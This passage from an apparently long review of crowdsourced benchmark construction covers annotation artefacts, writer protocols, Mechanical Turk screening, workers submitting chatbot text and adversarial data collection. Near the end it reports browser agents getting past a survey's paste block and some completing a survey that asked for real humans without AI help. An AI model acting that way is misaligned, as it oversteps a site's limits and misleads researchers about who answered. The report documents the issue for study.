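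Hu and colleagues also tested a RoBERTa model trained on a Chinese translation of MultiNLI, giving it both sentences. Its accuracy was 78.9% on the first set, 77.3% on the second, 71.3% with encouragement and 70.8% with the strict limit. Most of the drop came with encouragement and a bonus, and the limit added little. For the weaker BERT, the limit lowered accuracy by a further 2.8 points.

The model had learned from data in which negation often means contradiction, so its accuracy should fall when writers improve the test by no longer following that pattern. But the items may also have become less clear, which would lower accuracy without improving the test. All five labels agreed on 63.5% of the pairs in the second set and on about 57% in the third and fourth.

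### Giving writers something to edit

A requester can also change the material writers start from instead of restricting their words. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, compared five protocols for collecting NLI items. Nineteen professional annotators wrote the items using premises from Wikipedia, with about ten working on each protocol. Each protocol produced 8,500 training items.

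In the baseline protocol, writers read one sentence and filled three empty boxes, one per label. A second protocol replaced the sentence with a paragraph. In two others, the boxes already contained either a copy of the premise or a similar sentence, which writers edited to fit each label. For example, one writer contradicted a statement that a view is believed to "promote" Deaf people's rights by changing the verb to "demote".

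The fifth protocol showed writers a second, similar premise. They had to write one sentence that was true only of the first premise and another that was false only of the first. If the first premise is about a Swedish dancer who worked in America and the second is about one who stayed in Sweden, "He never left Sweden" qualifies as the false sentence, but "He never danced" does not, because it is false of both. The rule excludes contradictions that would work for almost any premise. Bowman and colleagues found no simple way to collect neutral sentences under this rule, so the protocol's items have only two labels.

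| Protocol | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Average score on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57.9% | 72.2 |
| Paragraph as premise | 48.3% | 70.3 |
| Boxes filled with the premise | 40.4% | 69.6 |
| Boxes filled with a similar sentence | 45.1% | 70.3 |
| Contrasting premise (two labels) | 56.9% | 69.2 |

Guessing among three labels is right about a third of the time, so filling the boxes with the premise removed most of the classifier's advantage over guessing. In the baseline items, the strongest cue was "never", with 231 of its 255 occurrences in contradictions. When writers edited the premise, the strongest cue was "years", with 135 of its 239 occurrences in neutral hypotheses. This cue was probably weaker because all three hypotheses began as the same sentence, so most of their words had no link to a label.

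The baseline for the contrast protocol's 56.9% is 50%, the score expected from guessing between two labels. A classifier trained on a two-label MultiNLI sample of the same size scored 62.4%. The links between words and labels were only slightly weaker than in comparable MultiNLI items, and "only", "never" and "no" were still associated with contradiction.

Nobody validated these items, so a low hypothesis-only score could mean that many labels were wrong. Bowman and colleagues checked this by giving RoBERTa both the premise and the hypothesis. When writers edited the premise, its accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 84.8% for the baseline, whereas hypothesis-only accuracy fell by 17.5 points. Wrong labels would probably have reduced both scores, so they do not explain much of the drop in hypothesis-only accuracy.

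Writers took three to four minutes per premise under every protocol, so editing was neither faster, as the researchers had hoped, nor slower. Han and colleagues' required-word rule reduced artefacts less and took twice as long, although the comparison is rough because the writers, premises and classifiers differed.

This check could miss one kind of cue. When a hypothesis is an edited copy of its premise, a model given both can find the few words that changed. If writers make similar changes for the same label, those changes are a cue that a hypothesis-only classifier can't detect, because it has no premise to compare with the hypothesis.

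### The same hypothesis under every label

Editing can also guarantee that one part of an item doesn't reveal the label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid Mechanical Turk workers to edit existing SNLI items so that the correct label changed. Some workers edited only the premise, and others edited only the hypothesis. Both groups had to write a version for each of the two other labels and avoid unnecessary changes.

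In one item, the premise "An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair" entails the hypothesis "There is an elderly woman in a crowd". A worker changed "woman" in the premise to "person", which made the hypothesis neutral. Editing the premise again to contradict the hypothesis gives three items with the same hypothesis and three different labels.

A hypothesis-only classifier has to give the same answer to all three, so it gets exactly one right. Suppose its accuracy on the original items is *a*. Whenever it gets the original right, it gets both edited versions wrong. Whenever it gets the original wrong, it gets one of the two edited versions right. So its accuracy on the edited versions is:

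(1 − *a*) / 2

A hypothesis-only classifier trained on all of SNLI scored 69.0% on the original items, so the formula predicts 15.5% on items with edited premises. Kaushik and colleagues measured 15.4%. Accuracy averaged over an original item and its two edited versions is always one third, however many artefacts the hypothesis contains. WinoGrande's twin pairs work on the same principle, because each option is the correct answer for exactly one of the twins.

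The guarantee does not cover newly written hypotheses. The same classifier scored 53.2% on items in which workers had edited the hypothesis, well above the 34.6% from always choosing the most common label. The workers evidently still used some of the same words as SNLI's original writers.

The classifier's combined score on all the edited items is 34.3%, which looks like chance, so this problem doesn't show up in it. The score is the average of 15.4% on the edited premises, where the cues mislead the classifier, and 53.2% on the edited hypotheses, where they help it. A requester who wants to know whether writers have stopped using cues should report the two sets separately.

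*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) found that, in the original items that workers edited, most hypotheses with "no", "not" or "n't" were contradictions. Adding the edited items increased that share and strengthened the link between entailment and hypotheses that repeat the premise's words. If the quickest way to turn an entailment into a contradiction is to insert "not", asking for small changes encourages writers to use a word that already predicted contradiction.

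The edits also took longer and cost more than ordinary writing. Workers spent about four minutes on each NLI revision, while Han and colleagues' unrestricted writers needed about 31 seconds per sentence. Each revision cost $0.65, plus $0.15 for each check by another worker. Kaushik and colleagues spent $10,778 in total on the NLI data and a similar collection of film reviews. They discarded about 9% of the NLI data because at least one label had no valid version.

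### Right answers to a different question

Multiple-choice items have another problem, which is that people write wrong answers differently from right ones. Schwartz and colleagues had shown this with the endings in the Story Cloze task. In *Social IQA*, Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid it by having workers write right answers to a different question and using those as wrong answers to the question in the test.

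Social IQa has 37,588 questions about social situations, each with three options. In one, Alex has spilled food all over the floor, and the question is what Alex will want to do next. A right answer is "mop up". Other workers saw the same situation with a different question, such as what Alex needed to do beforehand, and wrote right answers to that. One of their answers, "get ready to eat", makes sense before the spill but not after it, so it can serve as a wrong option for the first question. Because its writer was trying to be right, it should have none of the style of a deliberately wrong answer.

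Sap and colleagues also collected ordinary wrong answers. They used a dictionary of emotional ratings to score the words in each option for pleasantness, intensity and sense of control. The reused answers differed from the right ones by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. The ordinary wrong answers differed more in pleasantness and control, but not in intensity.

Some cues remained in the finished benchmark, even though Sap and colleagues had also used a classifier trained on style to remove easy items from the development and test sets. BERT scored 45.5% when given only the options, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 66.0% with the full item. The paper does not report separate scores for questions with reused and ordinary wrong answers, so we can't tell how much the reuse contributed or which options the remaining cues came from.

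Reuse may even introduce its own cue. Questions about what someone will want to do next make up 29% of the benchmark, and questions about what they needed to do beforehand are less common. A model could learn to prefer options that sound like plans for afterwards, without knowing the question. Including both questions in the test would remove this advantage, as a twin pair does, because each option would be the right answer to one of them.

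### A fairer test or better training data?

Researchers have used these rules to build fairer tests, in which a model can't score well by exploiting artefacts, and to collect better training data, from which a model learns something that helps it elsewhere. A rule that achieves the first goal may still fail at the second.

Bowman and colleagues were mainly interested in training. They trained RoBERTa on each of their five datasets, trained it further on eight other language tasks, and averaged its scores. RoBERTa averaged 67.3 without any NLI training, and every dataset improved on that. The baseline dataset raised the average most, to 72.2, ahead of all four new protocols. The top datasets ranked in the same order with XLNet, another language model of the time, though the gaps were smaller.

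Bowman and colleagues collected the datasets one after another, and many annotators worked on several, so those annotators had received more feedback by the time they reached the later ones. If anything, this favoured the new protocols, which makes it harder to dismiss the baseline's advantage as an accident of the design.

Parrish and colleagues also found that involving linguists did not improve accuracy on outside test sets, although their data did improve accuracy on some challenge sets built to test particular skills. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found something similar for label-flipping edits. They trained RoBERTa on 8,300 of Kaushik and colleagues' original and edited items and, separately, on samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI items. Training on the set with edited items did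 not give better accuracy on MultiNLI.

MultiNLI is not an ideal outside test because it contains many of the same artefacts as SNLI. A model that had stopped treating "not" as a sign of contradiction would lose some points on items where that cue gives the right label. But this can't fully explain the result, because the edited items also failed to help on tests where the cue is misleading. Huang and colleagues used MultiNLI items with the words "and false is not true" added to every hypothesis, which leaves the right label unchanged. The model trained on edited items did worse on this test than the models trained on ordinary items.

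Joshi and He found the same with real MultiNLI sentences. They selected hypotheses that contain a negation but are not contradictions. Models trained on ordinary SNLI items labelled 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 55.7% for models trained on the edited set. This fits their finding that the edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction.

Lack of variety is another likely reason. An edited item repeats most of the original, so Huang and colleagues' edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an ordinary set of the same size. Writers also tend to make the same kinds of change. If they always change "eating" to "drinking", a model learns to rely on the verb and may miss a change from "two children" to "three children".

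Joshi and He tested this by training RoBERTa on 700 original items and 700 edits of a single type. When the edits only inserted words, the model scored 79.3% on other items with insertions, while a model trained on ordinary items scored 74.9%. But on items where writers had replaced a word, it scored 67.8%, lower than the 75.2% scored by the model trained on ordinary items.

They also worked out when such narrow edits do harm in a simplified mathematical model. It has a set of genuine features, which really determine the label, and an artefact that is equally informative in training but useless in the test. Let the total strength of the genuine features be 1, and let *s* be the strength of those that writers edit. A linear classifier trained with the edits then makes larger errors than one trained without them if:

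*s* < (1 + √13) / 6 ≈ 0.77

Editing removes the label's link to the artefact, but also its link to any genuine feature that writers left unchanged. In this model, edits that cover half of the genuine signal therefore do more harm than good. The exact threshold does not apply to real language models, which are not linear, but the experiments are consistent with the model. Joshi and He found that, with the number of items held constant, accuracy on MultiNLI rose as they included more types of edit.

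Looser edits may avoid some of this problem. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite film reviews to express the opposite opinion, allowing larger changes. In some settings, these reviews were better training data than the hand-edited ones.

These failures matter less for current models, which rarely train on a benchmark's own items and so can't learn its writers' habits from them. Huang and colleagues still saw value in label-flipping edits for test sets, because these edits can fill systematic gaps in what a test covers and keep it useful for longer.

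## Which ways of screening and training writers improve the items?

Requesters can choose who may accept a task and train those workers before using their work. On Mechanical Turk, requesters usually required an approval rate of at least 95%, a minimum number of approved HITs, and residence in a particular country. They sometimes also required workers to pass an entrance test.

Nearly all the research on these screening methods uses surveys, in which people mostly choose from fixed answers. It shows whether workers pay attention, which writers also need to do, but an attentive person can still write bad test items.

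### Does a high approval rate predict good work?

Approval rates once helped identify attentive workers. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) describes an earlier experiment with attention checks, which are questions that anyone who reads them can answer. Of workers with an approval rate above 95%, 2.6% failed at least one check, compared with 33.9% of those with a rate below 90%.

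By 2024, requiring a 95% approval rate made almost no difference to whether workers passed attention checks. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, gave three groups of workers a questionnaire with five checks, one of which asked how far they agreed that a person diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad. Fewer than 20% passed all five in both the group with the 95% requirement and the group with no requirement. Among workers with Amazon's "Masters" status, about 90% passed.

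Shimoni and Axelrod also asked every question twice in different words. The two sets of answers had an average correlation of about 0.7 for Masters and 0.11 for workers recruited without a gate. The 95% group was not significantly better than the group without a gate. A second experiment with another questionnaire gave similar results.

The approval rate stopped working as a filter because requesters rarely rejected work. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers rejected 0.5% of 40 million assignments they ran through CloudResearch, a company that helps with studies on Mechanical Turk, though studies of data quality typically find that 8% to 12% of responses are poor. If the average worker has 0.5% of assignments rejected, a 95% approval requirement excludes only workers with at least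 ten times the average rejection rate.

Researchers have reasons to approve bad work. Many ethics boards forbid them to withhold payment, checking takes time, and a rejection might punish a worker who made an honest effort.

Stricter approval requirements can exclude newer workers and leave few who qualify. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* cites research that found 99% approval and about 2,500 approved HITs more effective, but it also cites workers' complaints that the 99% threshold mainly excludes newcomers. A worker with 200 HITs falls below 99% after three rejections, while one with 10,000 can have a hundred rejections and still qualify. Hauser and colleagues found fewer than 3,500 US workers on the platform with at least 1,000 HITs and a 99% approval rate.

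Strict entry requirements also let through a lot of bad work. *The Hidden Cost* reports a 22.34% failure rate on attention checks among Masters with at least 1,000 approved HITs and a 98% approval rate. This is much worse than Shimoni and Axelrod's result for Masters, though differences in the checks may explain the gap. *Designing Value-Centered Consent Interfaces* (2024) required 1,000 HITs and an approval rate above 95%, but still rejected 60.47% of submissions. It rejected only submissions with at least two problems, such as a failed attention check or irrelevant text.

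### The fall in quality from 2018

Researchers noticed a sudden rise in bad data in the summer of 2018. Chmielewski and Kucker (2020) compared survey data from before, during and after that summer and found that more participants failed validity checks, a standard personality test became less reliable, and well-known findings no longer replicated. Screening out suspect responses reduced these problems.

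In three surveys between 2018 and 2020, Ahler, Roush and Sood judged 25% to 35% of the data to be of dubious quality. They found no evidence that bots were widespread, though many people had blamed them for the bad data. Hauser and colleagues cite research that traced many of the bad responses to people outside the United States who had hidden their location to enter surveys for Americans, which restricting a survey by country does not prevent.

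The problem persisted when Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, gave workers 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one should disagree with the other, so the answers should correlate negatively. On Mechanical Turk, over 96% of the pairs correlated positively, and neither attention checks nor recruiting only experienced workers with good records solved this. Most pairs correlated negatively on two other platforms, Connect and Prolific.

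Some warnings about Mechanical Turk data went too far. One widely quoted study accepted only 14 of its 529 participants as genuine, but Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers*, point out that the study's authors had said it did not assess all Mechanical Turk data.

SNLI predates the fall in quality, while WinoGrande appeared a year after it began. The fall probably affected writing less than it affected these surveys, because someone who clicks at random can complete a questionnaire but can't write an acceptable twin pair. Validators are a greater worry, since they mostly choose from fixed answers.

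### Testing people on the task itself

An entrance test measures more directly whether workers can do the job. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) wanted workers who could judge summaries of documents. They started with 200 US workers who had more than 1,000 approved HITs and an approval rate of at least 99%.

These workers first studied the criteria, such as whether a summary was faithful to its document, and then rated three summaries. Sixty-two failed the attention check. Only 26 made at most one mistake on each criterion and could continue to a second task, rating 40 more summaries, which took about an hour. Twelve finished it, or 6% of the original 200. The whole process cost $514, or about $43 for each worker found.

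The 6% reflects which workers chose to continue as well as which had enough skill. Seven of the 26 never accepted the second task, and another seven gave up partway through. The entrance test paid about $2 an hour and the second task paid $7.50, so some capable people may have found better work.

The 12 workers agreed with one another more than three researchers did on the same task, but they matched expert judgments less well than Zhang and colleagues had hoped. A test that selects workers for agreement may pick people who make the same mistakes. A test for writers would have to include writing.

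### A randomised trial of four protocols

The best evidence about training writers comes from Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*. They recruited Mechanical Turk workers with at least 1,000 approved HITs and a 98% approval rate, and randomly assigned them to one of four protocols. Every worker read a passage and wrote two questions about it, each with four answer options. The instructions asked for one clearly right answer, plausible wrong ones, and little repetition of the passage's words.

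In the baseline protocol, workers received only this task. In the second, they also justified each question in one to three sentences, explaining how to find the answer and what made the question difficult. Nangia and colleagues hoped this would make writers assess their own work.

The other two protocols trained workers and gradually dropped the weaker ones:

1. Workers took two quizzes. In each, they compared pairs of questions and chose the less ambiguous, the harder, the more creative, and the one with better wrong options. They received immediate feedback on the first quiz.
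2. They wrote four questions, which three experts graded. The best 60% of workers continued.
3. They wrote questions in three more rounds, each of which produced 400 to 500 questions. After each round, workers received feedback, and the best 80% continued with a bonus.
4. Those who remained wrote the questions for the final dataset.

In the expert protocol, researchers did all the grading, which took about 30 minutes per worker in each round. In the crowd protocol, they graded only the tutorial and the first of the three rounds. They then promoted the best 20% of workers, who graded the other two rounds.

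Of the 150 workers who finished the tutorial, 20% reached the final round. The cut-offs alone would have left 31%, so some workers presumably dropped out.

The baseline protocol produced 1,558 questions, the protocol with justifications 1,534, the one with crowd feedback 1,600 and the one with expert feedback 1,580. Nangia and colleagues had ten people answer each of about 500 questions per protocol. They then compared human accuracy with that of RoBERTa and UnifiedQA, two now-obsolete models trained on other reading tests. The table covers only the 271 to 340 questions per protocol on which the human answers were unanimous.

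| Protocol | Cost per question | Human accuracy | RoBERTa accuracy | Human lead over RoBERTa | Human lead over UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $1.75 | 99.1% | 92.1% | 7.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Justification | $2.00 | 98.7% | 93.2% | 5.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Crowd feedback | $5.00 | 98.6% | 88.9% | 9.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Expert feedback | $3.76 | 99.3% | 85.4% | 13.9 points | 6.7 points |

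Expert feedback roughly doubled the human lead over both models. The two gaps between humans and RoBERTa differ by 6.9 points, but with so few questions, that difference has a standard error of two to three points, and the small number of writers adds further uncertainty.

The result also depends on counting only questions that people answered unanimously. On all the questions with ten answers, people outscored UnifiedQA by 3.0 points with expert feedback and 3.3 at baseline. People also found the expert-feedback questions harder, answering 92.8% correctly compared with 95.9% at baseline. Their answers were unanimous on 58% of the expert-feedback questions and 71% of the baseline questions. Training therefore produced more questions that were hard for models but clear to people, and more that people disagreed about.

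### Why did feedback from workers do less?

Workers graded inconsistently. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was only 0.33 among workers, compared with 0.65 among experts. Writers learn little from inconsistent grades, and requesters who rely on them may dismiss good writers.

Nangia and colleagues also used the answers of 90 models to estimate how difficult each question was. In the crowd protocol, difficulty rose most between the first and second of the three rounds, and the first was the only round that experts graded. Worker grading was also expensive, adding $85 for each writer who reached the final round.

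The expert protocol trained workers and dropped the weaker ones at the same time, so the trial can't show whether it taught people to write better or selected those who already could. To separate these effects, a requester could grade and drop workers in one group without giving them any feedback.

### Why did written justifications fail?

Many workers did not take the justifications seriously. In a sample of 100, about 48% were duplicates or near-duplicates of others. Nearly all of these were empty statements, such as the claim that a question required "good and deep knowledge". The remaining justifications were much better and often explained why a particular wrong option was tempting.

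SNLI's writers behaved the same way when they found a sentence that suited almost any caption. The protocol paid writers for any justification, even a poor one. Nangia and colleagues therefore leave open whether justifications would help if requesters excluded workers who submitted empty ones.

### What training did to artefacts

Harder questions do not necessarily have fewer artefacts. Nangia and colleagues trained RoBERTa on parts of the questions from each protocol and tested it on others from the same protocol, where guessing would score 25%.

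| Protocol | Passage and options | Question and options | Options only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.9% | 41.9% | 34.9% |
| Justification | 57.9% | 38.3% | 33.9% |
| Crowd feedback | 57.7% | 43.9% | 35.2% |
| Expert feedback | 52.0% | 42.8% | 35.7% |

A model that saw the passage and options but not the question did much worse on items whose writers had received expert feedback. One reason may be that baseline answers were short, averaging 3.7 words, and those of one or two words were usually copied from the passage. If the wrong options did not appear in the passage, a model could find the right one by matching words. With expert feedback, answers averaged 9.1 words, and longer answers more often paraphrased the passage.

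Most of the drop did not require expert feedback, though. The score also fell by about 12 points with either crowd feedback or justifications, although justifications did not make the questions harder. These scores vary considerably between training runs, especially for the baseline, which had a standard deviation of 4.7 points.

Without the passage, the model did about as well on the expert-feedback questions as on the baseline ones. Length was one remaining cue, because correct options tended to be longer than wrong ones under every protocol. A rule based on length alone scored 34.2% on the baseline questions and 34.3% on those with expert feedback, almost as much as the model that saw only the options.

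The experts' grading form covered clarity, close reading, creativity and wrong options, but not length. Writers had no reason to fix a pattern that nobody had mentioned to them. A requester could run a partial-input baseline after each round and tell writers in the feedback which cues were strongest, much as the linguists in Parrish and colleagues' study banned words that predicted a label.

Training may also be less effective than telling writers what kind of question to write. By the same estimate from 90 models, the expert-feedback questions were easier than those in QuAIL and CosmosQA, two benchmarks whose writers were required or encouraged to write particular kinds of question. The comparison is rough because those writers also worked from different passages, including blogs and personal stories.

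### Does higher pay buy better items?

Nangia and colleagues aimed to pay at least $15 an hour under all four protocols, so their trial does not test the effect of pay. They call their success with well-paid workers weak evidence in favour of fair pay. The near-duplicate justifications came from workers on the same pay, so good pay did not guarantee effort.

Doubling the pay per item makes careful work worth more per hour, but it also doubles the reward for rushing. A bonus for quality changes that incentive, as does access to further well-paid work, which the training protocols offered to the best writers. To measure the effect of pay, a requester would have to randomly assign writers to different rates and keep the instructions, screening and bonuses the same.

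Low pay can still mean that workers can't afford to work carefully. At WinoGrande's rate of $0.40 a pair, a worker who wanted to earn $15 an hour had 96 seconds to write both sentences and check them against the rules.

Decent pay can also be justified on grounds other than item quality. Kauffman, who turned to Mechanical Turk after a serious illness, had "no meaningful choice" about accepting low rates, although defenders of the marketplace said that workers chose to accept them. Kauffman writes that only a handful of institutions adopted guidelines on fair pay.

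### A few trained writers or many untrained ones

Selecting only the best writers leaves fewer of them, which makes it easier for a model to exploit their personal habits. Because Geva and colleagues had drawn attention to this problem, Nangia and colleagues set their cut-offs partly to keep enough people for the final round.

Cost, however, favours getting more questions from each trained writer. Training added about $2 to the price of each expert-feedback question, but after training a writer cost $1.75 per question, the same as an untrained one. If the same writers had produced ten times as many questions, training would have added only 20 cents to each, but each writer's habits would also have appeared in ten times as many questions.

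Training a large group of writers is expensive. Nangia and colleagues paid each writer who reached the final round of the expert protocol about $120 for six or seven hours of training work. At that price, training 387 writers, as many as MultiNLI had, would cost about $46,000, not counting those who failed. That is about three times what all the writing for WinoGrande cost.

There may also have been too few suitable workers. If 6% of the 3,500 US workers with strong records had passed a test as strict as Zhang and colleagues', about 210 would have qualified. That test was for rating summaries, so the number for writing items could be quite different.

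Geva and colleagues recommended using different writers for the training and test sets. A requester can also limit the damage from a small pool of writers by capping the number of items each person writes.

### Workers who submit a model's text

Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, writers have had another shortcut, pasting the instructions into a chatbot and submitting its output. SNLI, MultiNLI and WinoGrande predate ChatGPT, but the shortcut affects any benchmark that people write online now.

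Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made an early estimate of how often crowd workers use ChatGPT. Around 1 June 2023, they paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. They then trained a classifier to tell older summaries written by people from summaries written by ChatGPT, and applied it to 46 new summaries by 44 workers.

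The classifier attributed 21 of the summaries (46%) to a model at a probability threshold of 50%, and 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98%. The often-quoted range of 33% to 46% therefore reflects only the difference between the two thresholds. With statistical uncertainty included, the range across both thresholds is 20% to 61%.

Keystroke records supported the estimate. All 15 summaries flagged at the stricter threshold involved pasting, and the classifier judged all five summaries typed without pasting to be human. However, summarising is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the estimate may not apply to other kinds of writing.

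In the follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used the same task with 720 workers on Prolific, a platform designed for research. They tested whether asking workers not to use a model, or making it technically harder to use one, reduced model use. An estimated 27.6% of summaries were model-written with neither measure, 24.0% with a direct request, 24.1% with pasting disabled and 15.8% with both. Asking people to use their "own words" had no clear effect.

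Summaries that the classifier attributed to a model were more similar to each other than human ones were, but they kept more of the abstract's key terms. A requester who checks each text separately might therefore prefer them, and would miss the loss of variety. Direct requests also had a drawback, because the human summaries written after them contained fewer key terms.

### What researchers found in 2025 and 2026

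Workers' use of language models became a much worse problem on Mechanical Turk. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They accepted only US participants with approval rates above 98% and paid $15 an hour. They suspected participants of using a model if they admitted it, if they both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, or if they pasted at least as many times as there were open questions. They suspected 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk.

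The second figure may describe fewer than 49 independent people, because 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related IP addresses. Some may also have said they used a model only because they were clicking at random. Even so, neither a strict approval requirement nor reasonable pay kept such responses out.

Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of Mechanical Turk participants may have used a language model even when copy and paste was disabled. Useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies, made up 29.4% of the total.

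Researchers who collect free text know that crowd workers may submit model-written answers, but they have no reliable defence against this. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had noticed model-written answers. The number who received them is probably higher, because more experienced researchers reported them more often and some of the others may not have looked.

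Of the 44, 28 treated unusually fast work as a warning sign, but this check may miss many cases. The people Xu and Malkin suspected of using a model took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, so a minimum time would not have caught them. The difference was not statistically significant.

None of these studies asked workers to write test items, so the effect on artefacts is unknown. One risk is that writers will turn to a chatbot only for the label they find hardest, which would make the chatbot's style a cue for that label. Such a cue could be strong, since Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West's classifier recognised ChatGPT's summaries with 97% accuracy even on abstracts it had not seen in training.

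Agents that operate a web browser make copying and pasting unnecessary. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three such agents to complete the survey. Anthropic's Claude agent got past the block on pasting and finished 18 of 30 attempts. But when the survey included a request for answers from real people without AI help, Claude refused all 30 times. Google's Gemini agent refused every version, and Perplexity's completed 7 of 30 attempts at the version with that request. Xu and Malkin did not tell the agents to lie about being AI, though a worker who wanted the payment might.

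## What happens to a test set when writers are paid to fool a model?

A bonus for good items only works if someone can tell which items are good. In adversarial collection, requesters judge this partly by whether a model answers an item wrongly, and they ask or pay writers for items that it does. Writers then can't rely on tricks the model has already learned, such as contradicting a caption with "nobody" or "sleeping".

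### How the loop works

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, describe an NLI benchmark that they collected this way on Mechanical Turk. Each item went through these steps:

1. The writer received a short passage as the premise, along with a target label such as contradiction.
2. The writer submitted a hypothesis to fit that label.
3. A model labelled the pair at once, and the writer saw how probable it had found each label.
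4. If the model chose the target label, the writer tried again, up to a limit of five attempts in the first round and ten in later ones. If it chose another label, the writer explained what might have misled it.
5. Two validators checked each item that had fooled the model, and a third broke ties.
6. If validators confirmed the writer's label, the writer earned a bonus on top of the standard rate.

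In one item, the premise mentions the assassination of a Mexican journalist, and the hypothesis is that another individual "laid waste" to him. The target label was entailment, but the model predicted neutral. The writer guessed that the model had not learned the phrase.

Only confirmed model errors could enter the test set. The training set also included items that the model had labelled correctly.

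### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new items and had writers try to fool it. They used BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the other two. In those two rounds, they trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random starting points and picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. The premises came from Wikipedia, and the third round added news, fiction, transcripts and how-to guides. Pay rose as the rounds became harder, though Nie and colleagues give no amounts.

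| Round | Items on which model and writer disagreed | Confirmed model errors | Average attempts | RoBERTa accuracy, whole item | RoBERTa accuracy, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 73.8% | 49.7% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 48.9% | 46.3% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 44.4% | 42.8% |

The last two columns give test scores after training on all three rounds and on older NLI data. Guessing would score 33%.

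The artefacts in SNLI and MultiNLI no longer predicted the labels. A classifier trained only on the hypotheses in those datasets scored between 29% and 33% on the three Adversarial NLI test sets, no better than chance. But a classifier trained only on the hypotheses in Adversarial NLI scored 51.0%, 42.6% and 41.5%, so the writers had left new cues.

In the second and third rounds, RoBERTa gained less than three points from seeing the premise. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the items. Their explanation is plausible because RoBERTa scored about 86% on MultiNLI after training on Adversarial NLI alone, so the training data was useful. However, the small gain also means that artefacts could account for most of RoBERTa's advantage over guessing in those two rounds.

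Nie and colleagues also reserved some writers for the test set, following Geva and colleagues' advice. RoBERTa scored 49.7% on these writers' items and 53.7% on the whole test set. Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible, but BERT's was larger, at about five points.

### Three models of rising strength

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, applied the method to reading questions in the style of SQuAD. The writer asked a question about a passage and highlighted the answer, and then the model gave its own. The model won if the two answers had a word-overlap F1 score above 40%, so "New York City" would still match "New York".

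Bartolo and colleagues collected 12,000 questions against each of three models: BiDAF (which predates BERT), BERT and RoBERTa. Workers needed 1,000 approved HITs, an approval rate above 98%, and a pass on a training task that the researchers marked by hand. Each HIT paid $2.00 and asked for up to five questions that the model would answer incorrectly. The whole project cost about $27,000.

| Model to fool | Attempts that succeeded | Average time per HIT | Questions validators could answer | Human F1 |
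|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 9 min 12 s | 88.0% | 78.5 |
| BERT | 47.1% | 12 min 2 s | 85.4% | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 11 min 26 s | 82.6% | 73.7 |

The reward per HIT was fixed, so writers' hourly pay fell when they faced a stronger model, from about $13 against BiDAF to about $10 against BERT. The questions also became harder for people, and validators could answer fewer of them, even though a question counted as answerable if just one of three validators gave a matching answer.

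The method did reduce one known artefact. The longest run of words that a question shares with its passage averages three words in SQuAD and two in the questions written against RoBERTa. Writers had an incentive to paraphrase because copied words helped the model.

### Do items that fool a model make better training data?

Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions and, separately, on each adversarial set. On ordinary SQuAD test questions, it scored 82.8 F1 after training on the ordinary questions, 80.0 after training on the set written against BiDAF, and 72.1 after training on the set written against RoBERTa itself. Training on questions written to fool a stronger model lowered the score more. Adding the adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set did not cause a similar drop.

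These comparisons can't separate the effect of the model from differences between workers. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues therefore randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to three groups (*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, 2021). One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool the comparable model ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. In all, 741 workers wrote questions. Everyone received $0.75 for five questions about a passage, and those facing a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, which could double their pay.

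From the BERT group's work and the ordinary questions, the researchers built three training sets of 11,300 questions, with the same number from each passage:

- questions that had fooled BERT
- a random sample of questions by writers who were trying to fool BERT, whether or not they had succeeded
- ordinary questions

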